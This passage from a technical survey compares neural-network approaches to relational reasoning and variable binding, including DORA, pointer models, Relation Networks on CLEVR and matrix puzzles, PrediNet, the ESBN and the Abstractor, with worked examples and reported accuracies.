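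DORA learns its roles by comparing objects. When two objects are active at once, any feature they share receives input from both and becomes about twice as active as the rest. A spare unit strengthens its connections to the most active features and comes to represent what the objects have in common. DORA learns relations of size and position from a competition between objects. More units code for a larger value on a dimension, so the object with that value wins and fires first. If the values are equal, the objects stay active together. DORA learns to respond to these three outcomes, which amount to "more", "less" and "same". It can then link roles into relations such as "above", which links "higher" for one object with "lower" for another.

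The researchers tested DORA on two video games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle sideways to hit a ball at blocks. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to hit the ball past an opponent. For its first 250 games of Breakout, DORA made random moves and learned relations such as *moreX* (further right) and *moreY* (higher) from the resulting screens, with no feedback on its play. It then learned by trial and error which moves brought rewards in which arrangements. For example, moving right tended to bring a reward when the ball was further right than the paddle.

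On its first game of Pong, DORA matched the paddle's up-and-down movement to the sideways movement it had learned from Breakout. It inferred that when the ball was higher than the paddle, the paddle should move up. The researchers report that DORA played at a high level both in that first game and on average over its first 100 games. They compared it with two people new to both games and four conventional deep networks. All four networks had reached or exceeded human level at Breakout but did poorly at Pong. After training on Pong, the networks did poorly at Breakout too, whereas DORA returned to Breakout with little difficulty. Transfer also worked in the other direction, from Pong to Breakout.

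DORA was trained without any screens from Pong, but it had already learned both *moreX* and *moreY* from Breakout, which also has a ball and a paddle. The new part was the pairing of one of these relations with movement along the other axis. This tests a real change of binding, but not whether DORA would recognise relations among unfamiliar kinds of objects.

DORA also had a good deal of built-in help. A separate program finds the edges in each screen, treats any closed outline as one object, and gives DORA its size, position and colour instead of raw pixels. This help was not enough by itself, since three of the four conventional networks received the same input and still failed. But none of the four received the relations as input. The experiment therefore shows that relations helped, but not that binding by timing did. A simpler system that received the difference between the ball's position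 and the paddle's might have transferred too.

*Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (2022) reports that, in later work, DORA learned its relations from a set of still images and then applied them to Breakout without further experience. This is a bigger step than going from Breakout to Pong, because the images did not come from a game.

### Addresses in a model of the prefrontal cortex

The pointer model of Kriete, Noelle and colleagues is based on brain anatomy. As Leon summarises it, the simulated prefrontal cortex consists of *stripes*, groups of units that can each hold a pattern of activity. Each stripe has a fixed identity with its own activation pattern, which serves as its address. Some stripes hold the addresses of other stripes. Simulated basal ganglia, modelled on structures deep in the brain, operate gates that control when a stripe takes in a new pattern, keeps its current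 one or sends it out.

In "I want to desk you", the word "desk" might be stored in stripe 5, while the stripe for the verb stores only the address of stripe 5. To retrieve the verb, the network uses that address to open the gate of stripe 5, which then outputs "desk". The verb stripe stores only addresses from a small set, all of which can occur in training, so an unusual verb is no harder to handle there than a common one. A network that stored the word directly in the verb stripe would need to have learned how to represent "desk" there.

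In its tests, the model handled new pairings of role and filler, but every filler was a word it had already seen in other roles. Pointers explain why the role does not matter. The tests did not include words the network had never seen in any role, and pointers do not explain how a stripe would store and reproduce such a word.

The designers supplied the stripes, their addresses and the gates, and the model learned when to open each gate. Another pointer model in Leon's survey learns more of its wiring. Its groups of neurons come to act as pointers to concepts through rapid changes in the connections between them, and the model can copy a value or check whether two values are equal. Webb, Sinha and Cohen later implemented the pointer idea as a memory of paired keys and values, which standard training methods could handle.

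### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Any of these mechanisms can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". In 1990 Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky that this was not enough. They accepted that he could wire a network to represent *aRb* (*a* stands in relation R to *b*) if and only if it represented *bRa*, but argued that one could equally wire a network to represent *aRb* if and only if it represented *The Last of the Mohicans*. This repeated the 1988 objection that a connectionist mind can be systematic but doesn't have to be, as a Classical mind does.

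Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky by narrowing the claim. Connectionism in general guarantees nothing because the label is so loose, but a tensor product architecture is more specific and does guarantee systematicity. If a network has vectors for *a*, *b*, R and the roles, and builds thoughts by multiplying and adding them, then it can build *bRa* whenever it can build *aRb*, because multiplication and addition work the same way for all vectors.

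This seems right. A symbol system can also have a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so Fodor and McLaughlin need to specify the right kind of symbol system, just as Smolensky needs to specify the right kind of network. But the guarantee holds only for a network that works this way. A network that learns its own representations might learn to work this way, or it might store each pairing of role and filler separately, and the argument is no reason to expect one over the other.

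The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a part. Fodor and McLaughlin require a thought to contain its parts, just as writing "John loves Mary" involves writing "John". The grid for *wo fe wo* above doesn't meet this requirement, because its columns are (9, 8), (−3, −1) and (−3, 4), and *wo* is (1, 2). Guarini counts this in Smolensky's favour. If the representation doesn't contain its parts as a sentence contains its words, the network isn't merely implementing a Classical system, and it escapes the dilemma Fodor and Pylyshyn posed. Fodor and McLaughlin also complained that there are many ways to split a vector into a sum. Guarini answers that "Jack loves Jill" can also be split in many ways, such as "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and that in both cases the machinery determines which split counts.

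Smolensky replied to Fodor and McLaughlin at length (McLaughlin, 1997, *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*). *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) summarises Smolensky's position as the claim that mental representations are vectors of activity that encode Classical trees, and that the structure of the trees explains how thoughts are built from concepts, even though the trees themselves cause nothing. Fodor dismisses this as a free lunch, because if only the activity of the units has effects, an explanation in terms of trees needs to show what difference the trees make. For someone building a network, it may be enough that one inner product recovers *wo* from the grid whenever a later step needs it, but Fodor wanted *wo* to have effects before anyone computed it.

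## The view that comparing pairs is enough: Relation Networks

Gasser and Colunga fixed in advance how their model of the infant results compares two syllables. A *Relation Network* (RN) also compares items two at a time, but it learns the comparison from examples. It has no registers, pointers or separate binding operation. If an RN handles new items as well as familiar ones, much of what looks like variable use may require only one good comparison, applied to every pair.

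Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the design in early 2017 in *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations* (Raposo, Santoro and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses predators and prey to explain why the network compares pairs. Whether one animal is predator or prey to another depends on the sizes of both, so a network that processes each animal alone misses the relation. A network that receives all the animals' features in one long list could find it, but would first have to learn which features belong to which animal.

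### One function for every pair

The best-known version comes from Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*:

RN(O) = f( Σ<sub>i,j</sub> g(o<sub>i</sub>, o<sub>j</sub>) )

O is a set of n items, and o<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of item i. The function g is an MLP that takes two embeddings and returns a vector describing how they relate. A Relation Network runs g on every pair, adds up the results, and passes the total to a second MLP, f, which produces the answer. Training adjusts g and f together using only the correct answers, so no one has to specify which relation g should compute.

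An ordinary MLP that receives all the items at once has separate weights for each position in its input. To compare any item with any other, it would have to learn the same comparison n² times for n items, or 100 times for ten. An RN learns a single comparison function, g, and applies it to all 100 pairs, so each scene provides 100 examples for training g. This removes part of the problem Marcus found in the copying network, but g still learns nothing about a feature that is 0 in every training item.

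Because the order of terms does not affect a sum, the network gives the same answer whatever order the items are listed in. Without the sum, it would have to learn that {table, chair, lamp} and {lamp, table, chair} describe the same room. But some tasks depend on order. Suppose g returns 1 when two different places hold the same syllable and 0 otherwise. Then *ga ni ga* (ABA) and *ga ni ni* (ABB) produce equal totals, so f cannot distinguish them.

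The remedy is to attach a position tag to each item's embedding. With tags, g can use one entry of its output for a match between positions 1 and 3 and another for a match between positions 2 and 3. The tag marks a role and shares a vector with the filler's features, so this is the closest an RN comes to binding a variable. But g receives the tag and features as one list of numbers, and nothing in the design makes it treat them differently.

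Many tasks also come with a question, which determines the relations that matter. If the question is about a large sphere, the distance between two small cubes is probably irrelevant. Santoro and colleagues therefore give g a third input, a vector q that represents the question:

answer = f( Σ<sub>i,j</sub> g(o<sub>i</sub>, o<sub>j</sub>, q) )

For questions in English, q comes from a recurrent network that trains along with the rest.

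### Which object is furthest from the grey one?

Suppose a scene contains a grey square at (0, 0), a red circle at (3, 4) and a blue square at (0, 2). One g that could answer the question returns two numbers for each pair of objects. If the first object is not grey, both numbers are 0. If it is grey, g puts the distance between the two objects in the first entry when the second object is red, and in the second entry when it is blue.

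There are nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and only two give anything other than zeros:

- g(grey, red, q) = (5, 0)
- g(grey, blue, q) = (0, 2)

The total is (5, 2). The first entry is larger, so f answers "red".

The total does not record which pair each number came from, so g's output has to identify the second object. Here it has one entry per colour, so a green object would have no entry. A different g could multiply the second object's whole embedding by 10 to the power of the distance. The total would then be 100,000 times the red object's embedding, plus 100 times the blue one's and 1 times the grey one's. This total would point in almost exactly the same direction as the red object's embedding, and the same method would work for a green object.

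An RN can therefore represent, at least approximately, a rule that applies to any item. But if training uses only grey, red and blue, both versions of g give the right answers, and the training signal does not favour the general one.

### Parts of an image as objects

An image does not come divided into objects, so Santoro and colleagues first process it with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. The network passes a 128 by 128 pixel image through four layers, each of which roughly halves the width and height, leaving a grid of about 8 by 8 cells. Each cell holds 24 numbers that describe one region of the image. They append the cell's coordinates to these numbers and pass the result to the RN as an "object".

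A cell might cover part of a sphere, two cubes at once or a patch of empty floor. The designers rely on training to make the cells useful. The drawback is the number of pairs, since 64 cells make about 4,000 and a grid twice as wide and twice as high would make 16 times as many. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, add that the few useful pairs may get lost among the many irrelevant ones in the sum. They also point out that g needs embeddings that contain everything about two complex objects to judge whether they are the same.

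Other inputs are easier to divide into objects. For text, each sentence is an object. For a scene given as a table, each row is an object, described by its position, colour, shape, material and size.

### The results of 2017

The main test was CLEVR, a set of 100,000 computer-generated images of simple solids with about a million questions, such as whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built it to expose networks that answer by using statistical shortcuts. None of the networks they tested did much better than chance at judging whether two objects shared an attribute. The best network scored 68.5% overall, compared with a human score of 92.6%, based on the majority answer of three online workers.

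Santoro and colleagues' RN scored 95.5% overall. On questions that compare attributes, it scored 97.1%, against 52.3% for the best earlier network trained only on images, questions and answers. Some of that gap came from training rather than design. When Santoro and colleagues retrained the earlier network with better settings, it scored 75.4% on these questions and 76.6% overall. Given tables instead of images, the RN scored 96.4%.

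CLEVR mixes questions about relations with questions about single objects, so Santoro and colleagues made a simpler set, Sort-of-CLEVR, that separates them. Each image shows six objects, each a square or a circle in a different colour. A convolutional network with an RN scored above 94% on both kinds of question. With an MLP in place of the RN, it did as well on single objects but reached only 63% on relations. On questions about the shape of the closest or furthest object, the MLP version scored 52.3%, which is close to guessing because there are only two shapes.

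In bAbI, a set of 20 text tasks, the network reads facts such as "Sandra picked up the football" and "Sandra went to the office" and answers questions such as "Where is the football?" The RN exceeded 95% accuracy on 18 tasks, while an earlier memory-based network had done so on 19. But on a task of simple induction, the RN had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with more than 50% for several competing models.

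The last experiment involved ten moving balls, some joined by invisible springs or rigid links. The RN received the balls' positions at 16 moments. It identified every connection correctly in 93% of test scenes and counted the connected groups correctly in 95%. An MLP of similar size did no better than chance on either task.

The CLEVR record lasted about a month, until *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (Perez, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) reported 97.6% with a general-purpose network that compared no pairs. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) describes that network's successor, which uses the question to scale and shift the features of a convolutional network and reached 97.7%. One variant scored 95.3% even though it could not pass information between positions in the image after the initial feature extraction. The extracted features presumably already described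 each location's surroundings. A high score on CLEVR is therefore weak evidence that a network compares pairs of objects.

Later systems closed most of the remaining gap on CLEVR. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, scored 98.9% with a chain of attention steps that write their results to a memory. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, scored 99.8% by using neural networks to turn the image into a table and the question into a program, then running the program with ordinary Python code. That system has explicit variables, but a high CLEVR score does not require them. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) lists 99.7% for both its own partly symbolic system and an entirely neural one.

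### What g could have memorised

CLEVR's test images were new, but they contained the same kinds of objects as the training images. Stabinger and colleagues count only 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour, which make 9,216 ordered pairs. If scenes of each size from three to ten objects are equally common, the 70,000 training scenes contain about 2.9 million ordered pairs of objects, so each of the 9,216 pairs occurs about 300 times on average. The function g could learn "same colour" as a list of eight matching colour pairs, and no CLEVR question would reveal this.

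*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) argues for the other side. The network applies the same g to every pair, which makes it hard to overfit to individual images. This is a good reason to expect the same behaviour at every position, but a weaker reason to expect it for every colour, because g receives the colour itself and can respond to each one differently.

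Johnson and colleagues also built a harder version of CLEVR that withholds some combinations of colour and shape from training. In training, cubes come in four colours and cylinders in the other four, and in the test the two shapes swap colours. FiLM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 75.6% on this version. Santoro and colleagues did not report a score for the RN. Even here, every colour and every shape occurs in training, and only their pairing is new.

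The 2017 papers contain some evidence of generalization beyond familiar scenes. Raposo and colleagues generated scenes from graphs that specify which types of object are positioned relative to which others. They trained an RN on 490 graphs and found that it could identify the relations in scenes from ten graphs withheld from training. In another experiment, they combined an RN with an external memory and showed the system scenes from five unfamiliar graphs, each with an arbitrary label. The system labelled 76% of scenes correctly on the second example of a graph and 93% on the fifth. With an MLP instead of the RN, it stayed at chance. These tests used new arrangements of relations but the same types of object as in training.

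Santoro and colleagues came closer to a test with new items when they applied the network trained on moving balls to motion-capture recordings of a person walking. It predicted which joints were connected, although its training data included no recordings of people. They show this in videos but report no score. The input was still a list of coordinates over time, and joints connected by a bone stay a constant distance apart, just as rigidly linked balls do.

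### When one comparison is not enough

An RN compares every pair of objects once. Relational match-to-sample also requires comparing two relations. In an RN, only f can make that second comparison, and its only input is the sum of the pairwise outputs.

*Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) tested this limit with scenes of eight coloured shapes. Each question names a starting object and a number of jumps, each to the nearest object not yet visited. The RN was accurate for one jump but much less accurate for more. The paper's own network repeats the comparison. At each step, it adds up the messages each item receives from the others, updates that item's vector and sends new messages. This network generally did well when it had at least as many steps as there were jumps. After 32 steps, it solved 94.1% of the hardest Sudoku puzzles in the paper's test, while a one-step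 version solved none.

The same explanation may not account for the RN's two failures on bAbI, even though those tasks required combining two or three facts. Palm and colleagues' network solved all 20 tasks in 13 of 15 training runs, and they found that a single step was enough. They suspect that either the tasks contain shortcuts or the final MLP does extra work.

### Matrix puzzles

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) tested an RN-based network much more strictly in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. Their puzzles resemble Raven's matrices and have eight candidates for the missing panel, so guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

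A program builds each puzzle from one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, number" means that the number of shapes increases from panel to panel. "XOR, shape, position" means that the third panel has a shape wherever exactly one of the first two does. Barrett and colleagues call such a combination a *triple*.

The Wild Relation Network (WReN) first turns each panel into an embedding with a position tag. For each candidate, it then adds that candidate to the eight given panels and runs an RN on all pairs of the nine to get a score. It chooses the candidate with the highest score.

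WReN was trained on 1.2 million puzzles and scored 62.6% on test puzzles made in the same way. The best competing network, an image classifier adapted to score one candidate answer at a time, scored 48.0%. A network that received only the candidate answers, without the puzzle, scored 22.4%.

Barrett and colleagues trained WReN on seven more sets of puzzles, each withholding something different. In the table, "familiar" is the accuracy on new puzzles made like the training puzzles, and "withheld" is the accuracy on puzzles that all involve what the training set withheld. For the last column, the network also had to predict which relations, objects and attributes the rules used.

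| Regime | What occurs only in the test puzzles | Familiar (%) | Withheld (%) | Withheld, trained with rule labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing but new puzzles | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes in one puzzle | 46.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples in one puzzle | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
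| Triples | 7 of 29 triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Line type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the colour and size scales | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing the withheld scores with one another, because some test sets may be harder than others. The drop from the familiar score is a better measure of generalization. It is about 15 points for interpolation, about 20 for new combinations of familiar rules, and between 44 and 52 for the last four regimes. On line type and shape colour, WReN scored exactly the same as the network that was not given the puzzle.

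Extrapolation comes closest to a withheld-item test, since the rules stay the same and the values are new. A network with a general rule for "each panel has a larger value than the last" should also work on values from the other half of the scale. But Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may not have encoded the new values properly. The test therefore cannot show whether the failure lies in the encoder or in g, which might have compared the values correctly if it had received good embeddings.

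Shape colour is a different kind of test because the network had already seen shapes in various colours and applied rules to the colour of lines, so only the combination was new. Barrett and colleagues say that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it for shapes, though they allow that people might be unsure what XOR means for size. But WReN had a specific reason to fail, because training encouraged it to learn that shape colour never matters. The puzzles include attributes that vary at random as a distraction, and no training puzzle had a rule about shape colour. Marcus's network similarly learned that the last digit was always 0.

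The rule labels help with only some of these problems. They nearly doubled the score on new pairs of attributes. In the extrapolation regime, they raised the score on familiar cases from 69.3% to 93.6%, but the score on withheld cases fell slightly.

Some of WReN's weakness comes from its own design. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) attributes part of it to the single round of comparisons. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, trained WReN on I-RAVEN, a different set of matrix puzzles with far fewer training examples. WReN scored 18.4% even on familiar kinds of puzzle, where their own network scored 95.9%. But their network's accuracy fell to between 32% and 81% in ten tests where the puzzles had a different rule structure from the training puzzles. Extrapolation on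 Barrett and colleagues' puzzles has also remained difficult for designs other than the RN. *Johnny* (2025), a later network for matrix puzzles, scored 13.0% on extrapolation, even with the rules of each puzzle as an extra training signal.

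## The view that relations must be kept apart from features

The function g in a Relation Network receives the features of both items, so it can learn a list of matching colours instead of what "same" means. Supporters of the *relational bottleneck* want to prevent this by keeping features out of the part of a network that applies the rule.

In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues define the bottleneck as any mechanism that passes only relations from perception to later reasoning. If later layers receive only "different, same, different" for an ABA sequence, anything they learn from the picture sequence dog, cat, dog also applies to plane, car, plane, even if no plane appeared in training.

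### What a rule can do without

Webb and colleagues also state the principle in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer, and Z whatever the network passes on in between. Z is *sufficient* if I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y), so that it keeps everything relevant to the answer. It is *minimal-sufficient* if, in addition, no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X; Z). In principle, a network could look for such a Z by minimizing

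I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where a larger β puts more weight on keeping relevant information.

Suppose the input is three images from a set of 100, and the task is to name their pattern, which is equally likely to be ABA, ABB or AAA. There are 9,900 possible ABA sequences, 9,900 ABB sequences and 100 AAA sequences, so the input holds about 12.6 bits of information, and the answer holds only 1.6. A list of which pairs of images match can take just three forms, one for each pattern, so it also holds 1.6 bits and is enough to name the pattern. It leaves out the 11 bits that identify the images. A network that keeps those 11 bits can use them to memorise its training examples.

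Finding a minimal representation from data is hard when the inputs are images. The proposed solution is to design the network so that Z can only be a set of pairwise relations, R = {r(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)}. A task is *relational* if some R is sufficient for it. On such tasks, this restriction discards no information the network needs and leaves fewer representations to search.

Whether relations stay separate from features depends on which functions r may be. If r could be any function of two items, it could return both embeddings and hide nothing. The g of a Relation Network is also a function of two items. In the bottleneck designs, r is an inner product, which reduces two embeddings to one number. Webb and colleagues regard this operation as inherently relational, but note that inner products can approximate any relation function if each item first passes through its own learned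 encoder. The inner product therefore makes comparison easy to learn but does not strictly rule out more unusual relations.

### Subtracting one item from another

PrediNet, an earlier DeepMind design, partly separated relations from features. Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, replacing g with subtraction. PrediNet divides an image into cells, as the Relation Network does, but it does not process every pair. Each of its 32 *heads* uses attention to pick out two objects. Weights shared by all the heads turn each object into 16 numbers. The head subtracts one list from the other, then passes on the 16 differences and the positions of the two objects.

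Two identical objects give a difference of zero whatever their colour or shape, provided the weights exclude position. When two objects differ, the difference still carries some information about their features, because red minus blue is not the same as green minus yellow.

PrediNet and an RN were tested on puzzles with objects on a three-by-three grid. They trained on pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, and were tested on hexominoes, made of six, and on striped squares. None of the test shapes or colours had occurred in training. PrediNet scored 100% at judging whether two objects were the same, while the RN scored about 73%, and guessing gives 50%. In a harder task, the top object had to appear in the bottom row beside two objects that differed. PrediNet scored 95.4% on the hexomino version and the RN 55.0%. But two plain MLPs also beat the RN on every task, so its low scores may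 reflect poor training in this set-up more than a fault in comparing pairs.

### A memory with two columns

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Webb and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps features entirely out of the part that applies the rule. It has an encoder, a controller and a memory. The encoder turns each image into an embedding. The controller, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network), applies the rule and gives the answer.

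The encoder and the controller interact only through the memory, which has two columns. For each image, a new row stores the encoder's embedding in the value column and a vector produced by the controller, the *key*, in the other. The key acts as the variable, the embedding is its value, and the row binds them.

Each image takes one step:

1. The encoder turns the image into an embedding z.
2. The controller takes in whatever it retrieved at the previous step and produces a new key. It also produces a gate, g, which is a number between 0 and 1.
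3. The network computes the inner product of z with every stored embedding v<sub>i</sub>. Softmax turns these scores into weights w<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1. An S-shaped function σ also turns each score into a *confidence* between 0 and 1, c<sub>i</sub> = σ(a(v<sub>i</sub> · z) + b), where training sets a and b.
4. The controller's next input is the weighted sum of the stored keys k<sub>i</sub> with their confidences attached, g Σ w<sub>i</sub>(k<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>).
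5. The network adds a row to the memory containing the new key and z.

After the last image, the controller has one extra step to use what it retrieved, then answers. The retrieval is indirection, since the network searches the memory with an image and gets back a key.

### An ABA problem, step by step

In one identity-rules problem, the first row is & % &, the second row is @ § ?, and the options are @, §, % and ¶. The ESBN receives the five known symbols and the four options as a sequence of nine images. This example assumes that every image scores 10 with itself and 0 with any other, that a = 1 and b = −5, and that the gate stays at 1. The keys are labeled k1 to k9.

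| Step | Image | Earlier match | What the controller retrieves | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | & | Memory is empty | Nothing | – |
| 2 | % | None | k1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | & | Step 1 | k1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | @ | None | Equal mix of k1 to k3 | 0.01 |
| 5 | § | None | Equal mix of k1 to k4 | 0.01 |
| 6 | @ (option 1) | Step 4 | k4 | 0.99 |
| 7 | § (option 2) | Step 5 | k5 | 0.99 |
| 8 | % (option 3) | Step 2 | k2 | 0.99 |
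| 9 | ¶ (option 4) | None | Equal mix of k1 to k8 | 0.01 |

At step 3 the controller retrieves k1 with high confidence, which means that the third image repeats the first. If the row had been & % %, it would have retrieved k2. To continue ABA in the second row, the controller must choose option 1, which repeats that row's first image and so retrieves k4.

The controller receives only the last two columns. Replacing & throughout with a character absent from the training data leaves those columns unchanged, as long as the encoder gives the new character an embedding that matches only itself.

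The confidence matters at step 2, when only one row is in memory. Softmax always gives a single row a weight of 1, so the controller retrieves k1 whether or not the images match. In same/different discrimination, the second image is also the last, so the controller can get the answer only from the confidence. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence, the ESBN scored 50% on that task, which is chance. It learned relational match-to-sample more slowly and did as well as before on distribution-of-three and identity rules, which only require the best match, however good it is. The ESBN can also solve same/different without the confidence. A version that instead started each problem with one learned row already in memory scored 100%.

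### Results with very few training images

Webb and colleagues compared the ESBN with six other networks: an LSTM without an external memory, a Transformer, PrediNet, an RN, and two networks with external memories, the Neural Turing Machine and Metalearned Neural Memory. The controllers in these last two receive the image embeddings directly, unlike the ESBN's. The table gives average accuracy over ten trained networks in the hardest condition for each task. Networks trained on two images for the same/different task and five for the others, and all the test images were new.

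| Network | Same/different (%) | Match-to-sample (%) | Distribution-of-three (%) | Identity rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 52.3 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 61.5 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| PrediNet | 68.5 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| RN | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
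| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

(All scores except PrediNet's on same/different come from networks that normalize the embeddings within each problem, without which most of them generalize worse and the ESBN drops to chance on same/different.)

The other networks also had some success with new images. With 15 training images, the Transformer scored 100% on same/different, 99.1% on match-to-sample, 92.7% on distribution-of-three and 92.0% on identity rules. The RN still scored 99.9% on same/different with five training images and failed only with two. The large gaps between the ESBN and the other networks appear when the number of training images drops from 15 to five. The main argument for the ESBN is therefore that it needs fewer images to learn the general rule.

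The identity rules task gives the cleanest comparison because most of its training problems remained in the five-image condition. In that condition, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 67.1%, while the ESBN's stayed above 99%. The Neural Turing Machine scored 64.9% on the same task, which suggests that an external memory is not enough if the controller also receives the images.

The ESBN also learned quickly, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on its training problems within 100 to 200 weight updates. On every task except same/different, the other networks took thousands or tens of thousands of updates.

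The ESBN's performance also hardly depended on how the encoder represented the images. Webb and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a single layer of fixed random weights. With five training images, the ESBN scored 100% on both distribution-of-three and identity rules, and 93.8% on match-to-sample. The Transformer depended much more on its encoder. With random weights, its score on identity rules fell from 98.3% to 47.8%, even when no images were withheld.

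### Why the RN struggled with rules about three images

Even when the test used familiar images, the RN scored only 35.6% on distribution-of-three and 41.5% on identity rules. Webb and colleagues suspect that the cause is its focus on pairs, since both tasks involve relations among three images. To apply the identity rule ABA, f has to recover the pattern from a sum over all 81 ordered pairs of the nine images, and then compare one row with the other.

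More data largely solved the problem. With 100,000 training problems instead of 10,000, the RN scored 84.5% on distribution-of-three and 89.2% on identity rules. With 50 images withheld, it scored 84.6% and 99.7%. The distribution-of-three averages have standard errors of about 10 points, so performance must have varied widely between networks. This check was impossible in the hardest condition, because five images do not make enough different problems for a larger training set.

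The original results also suggest a shortage of data. On distribution-of-three, the RN's accuracy oddly rose from 35.6% to 72.2% as the number of withheld images went from 0 to 85. The number of training problems stayed at 10,000, so each remaining image appeared more often.

A variant of the RN that also processes images in threes gained less from extra data than the standard RN did. Webb and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, the standard RN compares each pair in both orders and each image with itself, which trains g on more varied inputs, whereas the variant uses each combination once. Second, the tasks require comparing one set of three images with another, but the variant processes each triplet separately.

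### Do the keys behave like variables?

A key that stands for a variable should depend on an image's place in the problem, not on which image is there. Webb and colleagues checked this in one network that had learned distribution-of-three from five images. They plotted its keys along the two directions in which the keys varied most. The keys for the first three images formed three tight clusters. Keys from test problems, which used only new images, fell in almost exactly the same places. When one of a problem's first three images appeared again later, the network retrieved a key from the matching cluster.

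Part of this result follows from the architecture. The controller produces its first key before it has received anything, and its second before the memory has returned anything. Both keys would therefore be the same for every problem even in an untrained network. The third can vary only with the confidence of the match between the first two images. The controller still had to learn to produce three different keys and to use them.

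Keys from the later steps were more scattered. This does not matter in distribution-of-three, where the network only needs to look up images from the first row. But in the ABA example above, the controller also relies on k4, and the analysis did not cover that task.

Later work suggests that the keys need to encode little more than position. In *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*, Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues replaced the recurrent controller with an MLP, which has no memory of earlier steps. To compensate, they added a vector for the current step to each retrieved key. One version used random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal when long enough. The team reports that this simpler network can match or surpass the original ESBN's results.

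Webb and colleagues' review describes some behavioural evidence from a study in which networks learned to count out a requested number of objects. The Transformer took about as long to learn each new number as the one before, and an LSTM took longer each time. The ESBN learned the numbers up to four gradually, then mastered higher ones rapidly after learning five. It had learned to stop when the count matched the request, a procedure that is the same for every number. Children show a similar jump, although researchers disagree about what it means.

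The ESBN has been tested only on simple images of one character at a time. A scene with several objects would require another mechanism to select them one by one. Webb and colleagues leave open whether the images and the controller must be separated so strictly, and suggest that training could encourage the separation instead of the design enforcing it.

### Attention that retrieves symbols

The ESBN works through a problem one image at a time. Later designs make all the comparisons at once. CoRelNet passes a table of similarities to an ordinary network, while the *Abstractor* puts the bottleneck inside a Transformer. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, built the Abstractor by changing one part of attention. In ordinary attention, the output for item i is

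Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> v(x<sub>j</sub>)

where w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that i gives to item j, and v(x<sub>j</sub>) is a vector computed from j's features. The Abstractor's output is

Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub>

where s<sub>j</sub> is a *symbol*, a vector that identifies item j without describing it. In the simplest version, training produces one symbol for the first position, another for the second, and so on, whatever items fill them.

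For example, let *wo* be (2, 0), *fe* (0, 2), *ga* (−2, 0) and *ni* (0, −2). Let each syllable's embedding serve as its query, its key and its attention value. In *wo fe wo*, the third syllable has inner products of 4, 0 and 4 with the three positions, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.495, 0.009 and 0.495. If the symbols are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the outputs for the third syllable are:

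| Sequence | Ordinary attention | Abstractor |
|---|---|---|
| *wo fe wo* | (1.98, 0.02) | (0.495, 0.009, 0.495) |
| *ga ni ga* | (−1.98, −0.02) | (0.495, 0.009, 0.495) |
| *ga ni ni* | (−0.02, −1.98) | (0.009, 0.495, 0.495) |

Ordinary attention returns something close to the syllable itself, so its outputs for two ABA sequences with different syllables look unrelated. The Abstractor produces the same output for both and a different one for ABB. A real Transformer also adds position information to its embeddings, so its output would contain some information about the pattern, but mixed with the features of *wo* or *ga*.

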